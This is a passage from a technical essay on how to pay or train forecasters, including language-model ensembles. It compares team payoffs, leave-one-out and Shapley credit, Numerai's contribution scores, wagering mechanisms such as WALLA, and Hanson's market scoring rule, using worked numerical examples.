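If two forecasters report 0.3 and 0.9 and the event happens, separate training pushes their forecasts up in proportion to their errors, 0.7 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the pushes are proportional to 0.55 and 0.25, so the forecasts still move closer together. At λ = 1, both pushes are proportional to 0.4, and the gap stays the same. Above 1 the gap grows, which is why the paper limits λ to values between 0 and 1. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective also breaks down above 1 for many other losses.

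In the ten-forecaster example, the best weight on a private reading is 1/(2 − 0.9λ).

| λ | Weight on own reading | Member error | Error correlation | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.091 |

Setting λ to 0.9 achieves 97 per cent of the possible reduction in combined error and still penalizes pointless shifts. At 0.5, the ensemble gets more than half of that reduction, and its members are barely worse than honest ones.

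These figures assume that one training program adjusts all the members to minimize the shared total. Separate operators would respond less, because changing a member's report affects its own score fully but moves the average by only a tenth as much. If each operator received half its own score and half the team's, its members would report only 0.52 times their readings, and the combined error would be 0.256 instead of 0.168. To get the results in the table for λ = 0.5, the operator would have to count the team's score ten times as much as the member's own.

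An operator can choose λ by trying several values and comparing the combined forecasts on resolved questions kept out of training. Lin and colleagues' results suggest starting slightly below 1. They used the logarithmic version of this objective with a weight of 0.1 on members' own losses, which corresponds to λ = 0.9. On new questions, their eight-member Llama 3.2-3B ensemble had a combined loss of 0.43 with this objective, compared with 0.61 when trained on the team's loss alone. With 16 members, the loss fell to 0.39 with the mixed objective but rose to 0.96 with the team-only one.

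Weaker models needed more weight on their own losses. The two strongest models needed a weight of only 0.01 to come within one percentage point of the accuracy of separate training. Llama 3.2-3B needed 0.1, and the weakest model, Llama 3.2-1B, needed fully separate training. For three of the four models, some mixture had a lower loss on new questions than either separate or team-only training. Lin and colleagues trained each setting only once, so the best weight is uncertain, but the failure of team-only training is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

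### People who could see the group's estimate

Training results are weak evidence of how forecasters respond to a team payoff when they can see each other's answers. Bazazi and colleagues tested this with 141 people in 23 groups. Each group answered 16 questions about locations in London, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live, by placing dots on a map. Everyone gave a first answer and then a final one. On some questions, the map for the final answer also showed the average of the group's first answers.

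Under individual pay, a person earned an entry in a prize draw when their own answer was accurate. Under collective pay, everyone in the group earned an entry when the group's average was accurate. The paper is unclear about whether each group worked under both kinds of pay.

The researchers measured diversity by how far final answers lay from the average first answer, and group error by how far the average final answer lay from the truth. They report the probability that seeing the group's average affected each measure.

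| | Individual pay | Collective pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower diversity | 99.9% | 73% |
| Higher group error | 99.6% | 69% |

Individual pay therefore led people to follow their groups, which became less accurate. That fits the theory that a forecaster paid for its own accuracy should use what others know. The evidence for either effect under collective pay is weak.

The comparison between the two kinds of pay is less convincing. Overall, the probability that they differed was 76 per cent for diversity and 65 per cent for group error. Strong evidence of an effect in one condition and weak evidence in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ. Lower diversity alone can't explain the higher error, because if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average wouldn't have changed. People whose first answers were better may have moved further, but the study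 doesn't establish whether they did.

However, *The power of social influence*, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, cites a study by Andersson and colleagues in which individual incentives reduced the effect of conformity on predictions of stock prices. Bazazi and colleagues compared individual pay with collective pay, so both findings could be true if Andersson and colleagues compared individual pay with no pay.

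### Language models with shared rewards

No published experiment appears to compare individual and team rewards for language models that estimate quantities or probabilities. The closest experiments use questions with a fixed set of answers or problems with one correct solution.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested only individual rewards, with no team payoff for comparison. It promised debating models a payoff for each of their own correct answers, but only in the prompt. The promise did not significantly reduce how often they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, and in many cases they did so more often.

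*COSAC* (2026) trained language-model agents on multiple-choice science questions with three shared rewards. The first was the share of agents that answered correctly. The second equaled the first when the most common answer was correct and was zero otherwise. The third was an equal mixture of the two. If two of five agents are right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the first reward is 0.4 and the second is 0. Neither rewards useful disagreement. The experiment covered ten questions and mainly compared ways of assigning credit to agents.

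In *s³* (2026), a team earns a reward if at least one agent finds the correct answer, minus up to a quarter for the text the agents generate. According to the paper, rewarding the average agent would lead agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. The paper's own reward suits problems where someone can check the answer, but it would be useless for yes-or-no forecasts, because the team would always succeed if one agent said "yes" and another said "no".

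Turtel and colleagues suggest training several forecasting models jointly with the method that combines them, on one proper score. This experiment is still missing. It should include a condition that also gives some weight to each model's own score, because training on the shared score alone might fail for the reasons Lin and colleagues found, even if a mixture would have worked.

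## Paying each forecaster for what it adds

A team payoff rewards a member that added nothing as much as the member whose evidence made the forecast accurate. An operator can instead pay each member for its marginal contribution. The simplest way is leave-one-out payment, which compares the whole ensemble with the ensemble minus one member:

payment = score of everyone's average − score of the average without this member

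Suppose nine members' forecasts average 0.6 and a tenth reports 0.8, which raises the average to 0.62. If the event happens, the Brier penalty falls from 0.160 to 0.144 and the tenth member earns 0.016. If it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.360 to 0.384 and the member loses 0.024.

Under the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each forecaster's payment is how much it improves the ensemble when it joins, averaged over every order in which the forecasters could join one at a time. These payments always add up to the whole ensemble's improvement over having no forecasters, which leave-one-out payments generally don't.

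### Which report each payment favours

A forecaster's leave-one-out reward is the team's score minus the score of the average without that forecaster. The forecaster can't affect the score being subtracted, so it maximizes its reward by maximizing the team's score. Subtracting the group average in training likewise doesn't change which report is best. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves the equivalent result for agents trained on a shared reward.

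In the ten-forecaster example, each member again reports 10/11 of its reading and earns about 0.009, which is how much a tenth reading reduces the combined error.

The Shapley value leads to a different report, because it also counts the member's effect on smaller groups. A member that joins first is the whole ensemble, so its best report is the honest half of its reading. A member that joins last does best with 10/11. Averaging over all ten positions gives a weight of

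w = H / (H + K)

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and K is 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/100, or 1.55. The weight is therefore 0.65. The table measures pay as the reduction in squared error compared with reporting the shared mean of 0.

| | Individual score | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Team payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on own reading | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
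| Combined error | 0.275 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Pay per member | 0.50 | 0.084 | 0.009 | 0.909 |
| Total pay | 5.0 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 9.1 |

Leave-one-out payment produces the same forecasts as the team payoff for about a hundredth of the money. But it doesn't give members a stronger reason to gather evidence, because it subtracts the same amount whether or not they do. If a reading costs 0.04, members stop after the fourth reading, as they do under a team payoff, and the combined error is 0.2.

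Under the Shapley value, all ten members would buy a reading, since each expects to earn 0.084. The combined error is then 0.163, even though the members lean too far towards the shared mean. But the six extra readings cost 0.24 and reduce the error by only 0.037, so they are worth buying only if accuracy is worth much more to the operator than the operator pays for it.

Ben-Gal and Tong's results explain why the two payments differ. If an operator measures contributions by removing agents from the group, only the leave-one-out comparison is guaranteed to preserve the team's incentive. If the operator instead keeps the group the same size by averaging over what the absent agents would typically have produced, every comparison preserves that incentive, and so does the Shapley value.

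### Two forecasters with the same evidence

Leave-one-out payment can fail to reward useful members when they duplicate each other. Suppose the shared starting forecast is 0.5, two models read the same document and both report 0.8, and the event happens. Together they reduce the Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.04, an improvement of 0.21. Removing either model leaves the average at 0.8, so neither is paid. If both operators then withdraw their models, the ensemble loses the whole improvement.

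The Shapley value gives each model 0.105, because each has an even chance of joining first and earning the full 0.21. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, call the leave-one-out problem "mutual masking" and prove that the Shapley value divides the credit equally among identical correct answers. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, write that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no Shapley credit, but that describes leave-one-out payment better, since a single duplicate earns half the credit under the Shapley value.

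Real ensembles contain near-duplicates. In the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro hurt the ensemble's performance very little, but leaving out both might have hurt it much more. An operator who uses leave-one-out payments to decide which models to drop should therefore drop one at a time and recalculate the payments after each removal.

### How Numerai measures a contribution

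For years, the hedge fund Numerai has paid for marginal contributions. Outside participants submit predictions about stocks and can stake NMR, the company's cryptocurrency, on them. Numerai combines the submissions into a Meta Model, a stake-weighted average that guides its trades.

Its original contribution score removed each participant from the Meta Model and measured how much worse the Meta Model became. Numerai's *MMC(2)* replaced this with a score for the part of a submission that the Meta Model doesn't already explain. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the current steps. A program ranks the predictions and rescales them to a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and does the same to the Meta Model. It then subtracts the part of the submission that the Meta Model explains and takes the covariance of the remainder with the outcome. This comes to

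MMC = cov(submission, outcome) − overlap × cov(Meta Model, outcome)

where the overlap is the correlation between the submission and the Meta Model. Here is a made-up case with four stocks, skipping the ranking step. The overlap is 0.6, so the remainder is the submission minus 0.6 times the Meta Model.

| Stock | Meta Model | Submission | Remainder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
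| B | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The covariance of the remainder with the outcome is (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4)/4, so the MMC is 0.2. The formula also gives 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.2. A copy of the Meta Model leaves no remainder, so it scores 0.

MMC can score a less accurate submission above a perfect one. A participant who knew the outcomes in advance and submitted them, rescaled to a variance of 1, would get an MMC of 0.18. Submitting 1, −1, 1 and −1 would score 0.25, because adding those predictions to the Meta Model gives 2, 0, 0 and −2, which matches the pattern of the outcomes exactly. As with a team payoff, the highest-scoring submission fills in what the others miss, and its author may not believe it as a forecast. Rescaling does stop participants from raising their scores by making every prediction more extreme.

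### Does MMC punish originality?

In a Numerai forum discussion, *MMC Calculation "Punishes" Originality During Meta-Model Burns*, participants argued about what happens when the Meta Model does badly. Suppose its correlation with the outcome is −1 per cent, and two submissions each have a correlation of +1 per cent. One overlaps with the Meta Model by 0.99 and the other doesn't overlap at all. The near-copy has an MMC of about 2 per cent and the independent one has 1 per cent, because MMC subtracts the Meta Model's correlation in proportion to the overlap, and subtracting a negative number raises the score.

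One participant replied that the near-copy deserves more, since it must have found the few changes that turn a losing Meta Model into a winning one. Another had tested the formula by submitting a model and its mirror image in the same round. The model had a correlation of −0.015 with the outcome, an overlap of 0.69 and an MMC of +0.0027. The mirror image had the same figures with the signs reversed, so it predicted the outcome much better than the Meta Model but had a negative MMC.

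MMC measures how fast the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome changes as one mixes in a little of the submission. Suppose the Meta Model's correlation was −0.026, the figure that best fits the mirror test. Adding a tenth of the mirror image moves the covariance closer to zero, to −0.0245, but it also cancels part of the Meta Model and makes the predictions 7 per cent smaller. After rescaling to the original size, the correlation is slightly worse, at −0.0262. Without rescaling, the mirror image would have helped, because a fund that made smaller bets when its predictions were smaller would have lost less money.

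The complaint is right about risk. When the Meta Model does badly, a near-copy that does as badly has an MMC of about zero, while an original submission that does equally badly has a negative one. But if the Meta Model is right more often than not, overlap lowers the average MMC, so an original submission earns more over many rounds, despite larger losses in the bad ones.

### True Contribution and the current payout

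A useful prediction may not affect Numerai's trades, because an optimizer limits the risks in the portfolio. Numerai therefore introduced True Contribution, which measures a submission's effect on the portfolio's return. Numerai first tried to measure this effect by removing each participant in turn and rebuilding the portfolio, but the results depended heavily on stake size, and a participant with no stake always scored zero. Running the optimizer once for every participant also took a lot of computation.

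The final version scores each participant by how much the return would change if their stake grew slightly. One run of the optimizer gives this figure for everyone, and identical submissions get identical scores whatever their stakes. To make the scores less dependent on who else takes part, a program removes a random half of the stakes, recalculates, and averages the results over 100 repetitions. Repeating the whole procedure gave scores that correlated at 99.5 per cent with the first set.

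Numerai let participants choose whether to stake on True Contribution. In *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, it complained that people with poor True Contribution hadn't staked on it, and so were earning money while hurting the fund. Letting forecasters choose the score that determines their pay defeats the purpose of measuring contributions. Staking on MMC returned on 2 January 2024 (forum thread, *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*).

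Numerai now pays for both accuracy and contribution, and has changed the weights repeatedly. Numerai raised the multiplier on correlation from 0.5 to 0.75 and the one on MMC from 2 to 2.25 in January 2026. According to Numerai's *Staking*, rounds from 28 August used 3 × correlation + 15 × MMC, and rounds from 6 November use

return on stake = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

NCORR and NMMC are "neutral" versions of the two scores. For its sister tournament, Signals, Numerai defines NMMC as a neutralized prediction's contribution to a neutral version of the Meta Model. A submission with an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of 0.005 earns 24 per cent of its stake over the 60-day scoring period, while one with the same NCORR but an NMMC of zero earns 8 per cent. A participant can gain up to twice its stake and lose up to all of it. For rounds from 14 November, Numerai also planned to reduce the gains of submissions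 with high "churn".

Numerai paid out NMR worth $356,930 in August 2026, which shows that an operator can run such payments at scale. But this isn't evidence that the payments make forecasters more independent, because the company has no comparable group of forecasters under a different reward, and its published rules don't include data on how strongly participants' errors correlate.

### Training language models on their contributions

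Four recent studies trained language models with rewards based on some form of marginal contribution, and all reported gains. None involved forecasts or measured error correlation.

He and colleagues planted pairs of conflicting passages in software documentation and trained groups of four Qwen3.5-4B agents to find them. A group's answer was the combined list of its members' claims. After 40 training steps, they tested the groups on 16 new document collections. Recall is the share of planted contradictions found, precision is the share of claims that were right, and F1 combines the two. All figures are percentages.

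| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 |

Rewarding agents for their own success made the groups worse, even though an agent trained this way more than doubled its F1 when working alone. Each agent had learned to report more doubtful claims, and a group's list included every agent's mistakes. Team reward didn't prevent this because a careless agent received the same reward as a careful one.

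An example from the paper with four true contradictions shows how the rewards differ. A true claim gains the group 0.25, and a wrong one loses it 0.0625. The leave-one-out column was added here for comparison.

| Agent's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true, one of them shared with the next agent | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| The shared true claim and one wrong | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
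| Three wrong | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

Leave-one-out credit would penalize the second agent overall, even though it found a real contradiction. The Shapley value gives it half the credit. The reward that He and colleagues used in training also included a team component, weighted at one quarter, and passed some credit to agents whose messages others had cited. In a related test, the Shapley shares did just as well without the citation credit.

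In groups of eight, Shapley credit raised F1 only from 19.5 to 20.1 per cent, so most of the benefit was in precision. The result also depends on how the group combines its answers, because a wrong claim always makes a list worse, but a forecast that is too high can improve an average if the others are too low. An individual proper score already penalizes unjustified confidence, so forecasters rewarded that way would probably not show the same collapse in precision.

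Shared rewards also give each agent a noisy signal to learn from, because the reward depends partly on the other agents' luck. Ben-Gal and Tong studied this noise, which grows with the size of the team. They trained Llama-3.2-3B agents on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each agent proposed an answer, a router picked one at random, and the program scored only that answer. Before training, the leave-one-out signal was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three agents and 0.09 times as noisy in teams of nine.

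In groups of nine, agents rewarded for their own contributions beat matched copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. When Ben-Gal and Tong used the best learning rate for each reward, rewarding contributions gained 5.5 percentage points more, though the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 20. It had no clear advantage with three agents. It also did not clearly beat rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked, winning 21 of 30 comparisons. That reward normally trains agents to take selections from each other, but not when the router picks at random.

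In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments with a learned router, the program received only one answer's result, so they had to estimate what the other agents would have scored. After training, one such estimate was 15 times as noisy as the shared reward, although the exact contribution would have been much less noisy. Forecasting ensembles avoid this problem because the operator has every member's forecast and can calculate exactly what the average would be without any one of them. The operator should therefore get the benefit of paying each forecaster for what it adds without the extra noise.

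*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training teams in which a planner assigns research tasks to workers. The paper calls its credit Shapley-based, but SHARP calculates it by leave-one-out, masking one worker's output at a time and checking whether the final answer is still right. With Qwen3-8B, teams trained this way averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for a similar system that used only a shared reward. The proportion of worker calls that hurt the answer fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent, while 13.0 per cent helped and the remaining 83 per cent had no measured effect. Credit based on whether the final answer is right will often be zero for this reason, but a probability forecast almost always changes the ensemble's average a little.

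Chen and colleagues trained a single model to find varied solutions to mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program treated them as a team whose value rose with the number and variety of correct solutions. The program divided the usual reward among the correct solutions in proportion to their Shapley values. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 46.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.3 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 44.4 per cent with the best method that added a separate diversity bonus.

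Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. Replacing the Shapley value with leave-one-out credit lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 48.2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right from 66.5 to 64.1 per cent. Rewarding variety without tying it to correctness lowered accuracy much more, to 43.6 per cent. This supports the earlier point that diversity is only a means. But the researchers measured variety in the text of the solutions, and two different arguments can lead to the same wrong forecast. A forecasting program also can't give credit only to correct answers, because a probability of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong.

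Ben-Gal and Tong's result is therefore the most likely to carry over, since their proof doesn't depend on the task. Training forecasters on leave-one-out credit should favor the same forecasts as training on the team's score, but with less noise during learning, especially in large ensembles. It wouldn't fix problems with the team's score itself. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training several forecasting models on each reward and comparing their combined forecasts and error correlations on new questions.

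### Computing cost and noisy credit

When an ensemble averages its members' forecasts, each member's contribution is quick to compute. With ten members, leave-one-out rewards require ten extra averages, and exact Shapley values require 1,024. Exact values for twenty members would require about a million, but a program can estimate them from a random sample of the orders in which members could join the ensemble. In Chen and colleagues' training, the extra computation added about 4 seconds to steps that took 317.

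Measuring what each member adds takes much more computation if members talk to each other, because removing one would have changed what the others wrote. The operator must either rerun the discussion without that member or, as in SHARP, mask its messages, though the rest of the discussion will still reflect them.

Noise is a bigger problem for forecasting. Write a for the average of the other members, d for the change that one member makes to it, and y for the outcome. Under the Brier score, the member's leave-one-out payment is

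2d(y − a) − d²

Suppose the others average 0.6 and the tenth member correctly reports 0.7, so d is 0.01. Its expected payment is 0.0019 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.0092. If every question were like this, the member's average payment would be two standard errors above zero after about 93 questions. If it correctly reported 0.63 instead, that would take about 1,150 questions. An operator with 100 resolved questions can therefore identify members with a large advantage, but the ranking of the rest will mostly reflect luck.

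### Copies and changing partners

The two payments treat copies in opposite ways. Suppose an eleventh forecaster joins the ten-forecaster example, has no reading of its own, and copies one member's report. The average now counts that member's noise twice, so it becomes less accurate.

| | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Member's pay before the copy | 0.009 | 0.084 |
| Member's pay after the copy | −0.006 | 0.065 |
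| Copier's pay | −0.006 | 0.065 |

Under leave-one-out payment, nobody gains from copying and the copier loses money, but a rival willing to lose a little can copy a member's forecast to wipe out that member's pay. Under the Shapley value, copying earns the copier money. If a member's own operator submits the copy, the operator's total pay rises from 0.084 to 0.130. Anyone who pays forecasters by the Shapley value should therefore keep forecasts sealed and treat all entries from one source as a single member.

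A member's pay also depends on who else takes part. A member that correctly reports 0.8 expects to earn 0.0076 when the other nine average 0.6, and nothing when they average 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group unless a group's value is just the sum of its agents' contributions. A member's past pay is therefore a poor guide to its value in a new ensemble. An operator who keeps all the individual forecasts can instead recalculate what each member would have added to the new ensemble.

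### Earning money from the group's mistakes

Leave-one-out payment can also reward members that have no information about the events. Suppose the other nine members average 0.8 on events that happen 60 per cent of the time. A program that always reports 0 earns an average of 0.026 per question, while a member that honestly reports 0.6 earns only 0.008. The program helps by lowering the combined forecast to 0.72, but it adds only the information that the others are too high, which the operator could learn from past questions. If the operator corrects the others' average to 0.6 before calculating contributions, the program loses an average of 0.004 per question.

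Two members can create the errors that they are rewarded for correcting. In the earlier example of learner collusion, two forecasters who both believe 0.6 report 0.3 and 0.9 instead. Suppose 0.6 is also the shared starting forecast, so that honest reports would earn them nothing. Removing either forecaster then raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.33, so each earns 0.09 for cancelling an error that the other introduced.

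Neither member can gain from this alone, because its own shift raises only the other's pay, but an operator that runs both can collect 0.18 per question without improving the forecast. Leave-one-out payment therefore rewards learner collusion, which a team payoff merely fails to penalize. Under the Shapley value, each member earns zero on average, because whichever joins first makes the forecast worse by 0.09 and whichever joins second improves it by the same amount. A payer who prefers leave-one-out can get the same protection against a single owner by removing all of that owner's entries at once when calculating the payment, but this does not protect against separate owners who agree to split the proceeds.

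## Wagers and markets among forecasters

Forecasters can also pay each other. Each puts up a stake, and once the outcome is known, those with better scores take money from those with worse ones. The operator then needs little or no prize money. Whether copying is profitable depends on what each forecaster's score is compared against.

### The copier's sure gain

The usual benchmark is the average score of the other forecasters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the site's Peer score as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average logarithmic score of everyone else on the question. Weighted-score wagering applies the same idea to money. Each forecaster states a probability and a wager, and then wins or loses

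wager × (own score − wager-weighted average score of all forecasters)

Both sets of payments add up to zero. According to *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2015), the Brier version of this formula is essentially the only wagering method that satisfies a short list of desirable conditions. One is that nobody gains by splitting a wager among several identities, a property many contests lack.

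But the formula also pays forecasters who know nothing. Suppose two forecasters report 0.4 and 0.8, and a third copies their mean, 0.6.

| Brier penalty | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other two | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Copier | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Copier's advantage | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The copier's advantage of 0.04 is the diversity term of the other two forecasts, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The copier therefore collects the gain from averaging the two forecasts, which the operator could have done itself. If all three wager 1, the copier wins 0.027 rather than 0.04, because the average in the formula includes the copier's own score, and the other two lose 0.027 between them.

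An arbitrage is a payment that is positive whatever the outcome. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) proved that weighted-score wagering allows one whenever the other forecasters disagree with one another. The copier doesn't need to match the mean exactly. In this example, any report between about 0.553 and 0.632 guarantees a profit.

A forecaster with its own view still does best by reporting it honestly. If its evidence moves its belief from 0.6 to 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives it an expected advantage of 0.05. However, the copier gets 0.04 of that without gathering any evidence, so the evidence adds only 0.01. If gathering it takes more effort than that gain justifies, copying is the better choice.

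Under Metaculus' logarithmic score, a copier who sees forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 can earn 9.2 points whatever the outcome by reporting their normalised geometric mean, about 0.62. The median Peer score on such questions was about 2 as of November 2023. Metaculus acknowledges that people could get decent scores by copying the Community Prediction, the site's combined forecast, and hides it for the first part of many tournament questions. It can also give extra weight to forecasts made during the hidden period, or count only the forecast that stands when the period ends.

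Sealing the forecasts removes the easiest way to copy. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out that when everyone submits at once, a copier cannot know the mean forecast. This protection is weaker when the forecasters are language models, because an operator can ask the same public models the same question, average their answers, and probably get close enough to the mean on many questions.

### Scoring against the average forecast

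Chen, Devanur and colleagues remove the arbitrage by changing the benchmark from the average of the others' scores to the score of an average of their forecasts. A copier that reports 0.6 then faces a benchmark of 0.6 and earns nothing. A forecaster that believes 0.7 expects an advantage of 0.01, the same amount its evidence added under the old benchmark.

The operator keeps the difference. With wagers of 1 and reports of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it collects 0.04 whatever the outcome. The forecasters therefore lose money as a group, and each has a reason to take part only if it believes it knows better than the others. A forecaster whose best guess is the average of the others' reports expects to earn nothing.

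This benchmark can also reward a forecaster when a rival moves to its view. In an example from the paper, three forecasters report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the second believes 0.4. Its benchmark is the mean of the other two reports, also 0.4, so it earns nothing. If the first forecaster moves to 0.4, the second's benchmark rises to 0.55 and it expects a profit. The paper proves that this kind of effect is hard to avoid, because a wagering method must allow arbitrage if it varies smoothly with the reports, never charges forecasters who all agree, and always makes a forecaster worse off when a rival moves to its view.

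Individual scores reward herding if forecasters can make side payments. If two forecasters who believe 0.4 and 0.8 both report 0.6, their total Brier penalty falls by 0.08 whatever happens, and they can split the saving. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a method from 2020 that prevents such deals while keeping honest reporting optimal, but only if every report must stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

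*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) proposes arranging the forecasters in a ring and paying each one its own quadratic score minus that of the forecaster before it. If several neighbours pool their payments, all the scores in the middle cancel, leaving

last member's score − score of the forecaster just before the group

Only the last member's report affects the total, so the group gains nothing by changing the others' reports. If the last member reports anything other than its belief, it expects the group to lose by it. The method is unfair in that a forecaster's payment depends heavily on whether it happens to follow a strong or a weak forecaster. Shuffling the ring for each question would even this out over time.

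### Wagers as weights

In weighted-score wagering, a forecaster that expects to beat the average should bet as much as it can, and one that doesn't should bet nothing. The size of the wager therefore says little about how much better the forecast is. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a method called WALLA that makes the wager informative enough to serve as the forecast's weight in the combined forecast. Each model receives

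wager × (own score − benchmark − c × wager)

The benchmark depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and the operator chooses the constant c. If A is the model's expected advantage over the benchmark, its expected payout is A × wager − c × wager². The slope of this is A − 2c × wager, so the best wager is zero if A is negative and otherwise A/(2c), which is proportional to the expected advantage.

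As with an individual score, truthful prediction is optimal even after a forecaster has seen other forecasts, because its report affects only its own score. Weighted-score wagering lacks this guarantee, because its payout also depends on the other forecasters' share of the total wagers, which may be related to the outcome. Suppose a forecaster wagers 1, and well-informed rivals wager 3 in total when the event is going to happen and 1 when it isn't. The rivals' share is three-quarters if the event happens and a half if it doesn't. A forecaster that assigns the event a probability of 0.5 therefore has more at stake if it happens, and does best by reporting 0.6.

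WALLA has two versions, which differ in their benchmark. WALLA I uses the weighted average of the other models' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of their weighted average forecast. The table reuses the example of forecasters who report 0.4 and 0.8 with equal wagers. It sets c to 0.5, as in the experiments, which makes the best wager equal to A.

| | WALLA I: wager | WALLA I: expected payout | WALLA II: wager | WALLA II: expected payout |
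|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier reporting 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.00080 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster with evidence for 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Under WALLA I, the copier's payout is certain, and its forecast gets nearly as much weight as the informed one. Under WALLA II, the copier earns nothing and its forecast gets no weight, so WALLA II is clearly better for an operator who wants each piece of evidence to count once.

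WALLA II pays less for evidence, however. The evidence for 0.7 adds 0.00045 to a forecaster's payout under WALLA I but only 0.00005 under WALLA II, because the payout grows with the square of the advantage and a forecaster that already has a free advantage gains more from adding to it. A larger payment per point would fix this but cost the operator more. Neither version is self-financing, although Luo and colleagues prove that the operator's loss with these settings can't exceed 0.5 per question, however many models take part.

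### WALLA against central control

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' forecasts unchanged and trained a small network for each model to set its wager. Each network had access to its own model's internal state and its own payouts, but not to the other models. They mainly compared WALLA with a central network that had access to every model's internal state and could learn the best weights directly.

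The table shows the percentage of questions that the combined forecast got right. In the first and last rows, one randomly chosen model per question received the abstract of a relevant medical study.

| Test | Plain average | WALLA I | WALLA II | Central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, one with the abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Four different models, medical exams | 76.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
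| Four different models, general exams | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Four different models, one with the abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

WALLA achieved most of the gain that central control did, without pooling the models' private information. In the first row, a copy working alone was right 87.6 per cent of the time with the abstract and 63.1 per cent without it, so the wagers helped mainly by identifying the copy that had the evidence. On the general exams, neither WALLA nor the central network beat the best single model, which scored 87.2 per cent.

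One test used artificial forecasting questions in which the evidence moved a confident starting forecast towards 50 per cent, so the informed model was less confident than the others. Weighting models by their confidence did worse than a plain average, while WALLA gave the informed model the largest wager every time. WALLA's combined forecast was still further from the correct probability than the central network's, and the gap widened with more models because the uninformed models' small wagers added up. With 12 copies, eleven of them uninformed, WALLA I's error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.126, compared with 0.018 for the central network and 0.487 for a plain average.

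The networks also seem to have bet too much. On the general exams, all four models lost money on average, and two lost clearly more than chance would explain. They would have earned zero by betting nothing. They probably overbet because the researchers trained the networks to match the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is never negative. A model that is ahead by 0.2 half the time and behind by 0.2 the other half has no advantage and should bet nothing. Its best wagers in hindsight are 0.2 and 0, so its network learns to bet 0.1 and loses 0.005 per question, about as much as the models lost in the experiment. An operator paying real money would notice the losses and reduce the wagers.

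Luo and colleagues also raised the accuracy of WALLA I in the last row from 82.1 to 86.2 per cent by correcting all four models' stated probabilities for over- and underconfidence. The experiments show that wagers can carry useful information, but they did not test whether WALLA II stops copying in practice, because the models could not copy each other or misreport.

### Paying for moving the price

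A market lets forecasters act one after another and treats the current price as the combined forecast. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule pays each trader for improving on the price it found:

b × (log of the new probability of what happened − log of the old one)

The constant b sets how much money is at stake. Suppose b is 100 and a trader moves the price from 0.60 to 0.70. If the event happens, the trader earns 100 × ln(0.70/0.60), or 15.4. If not, it loses 100 × ln(0.40/0.30), or 28.8. A trader that believes 0.70 expects to gain 2.2, while one that believes 0.60 expects to lose 2.3. Leaving the price at 0.60 earns nothing, so a forecaster that copies the market price has no reason to trade.

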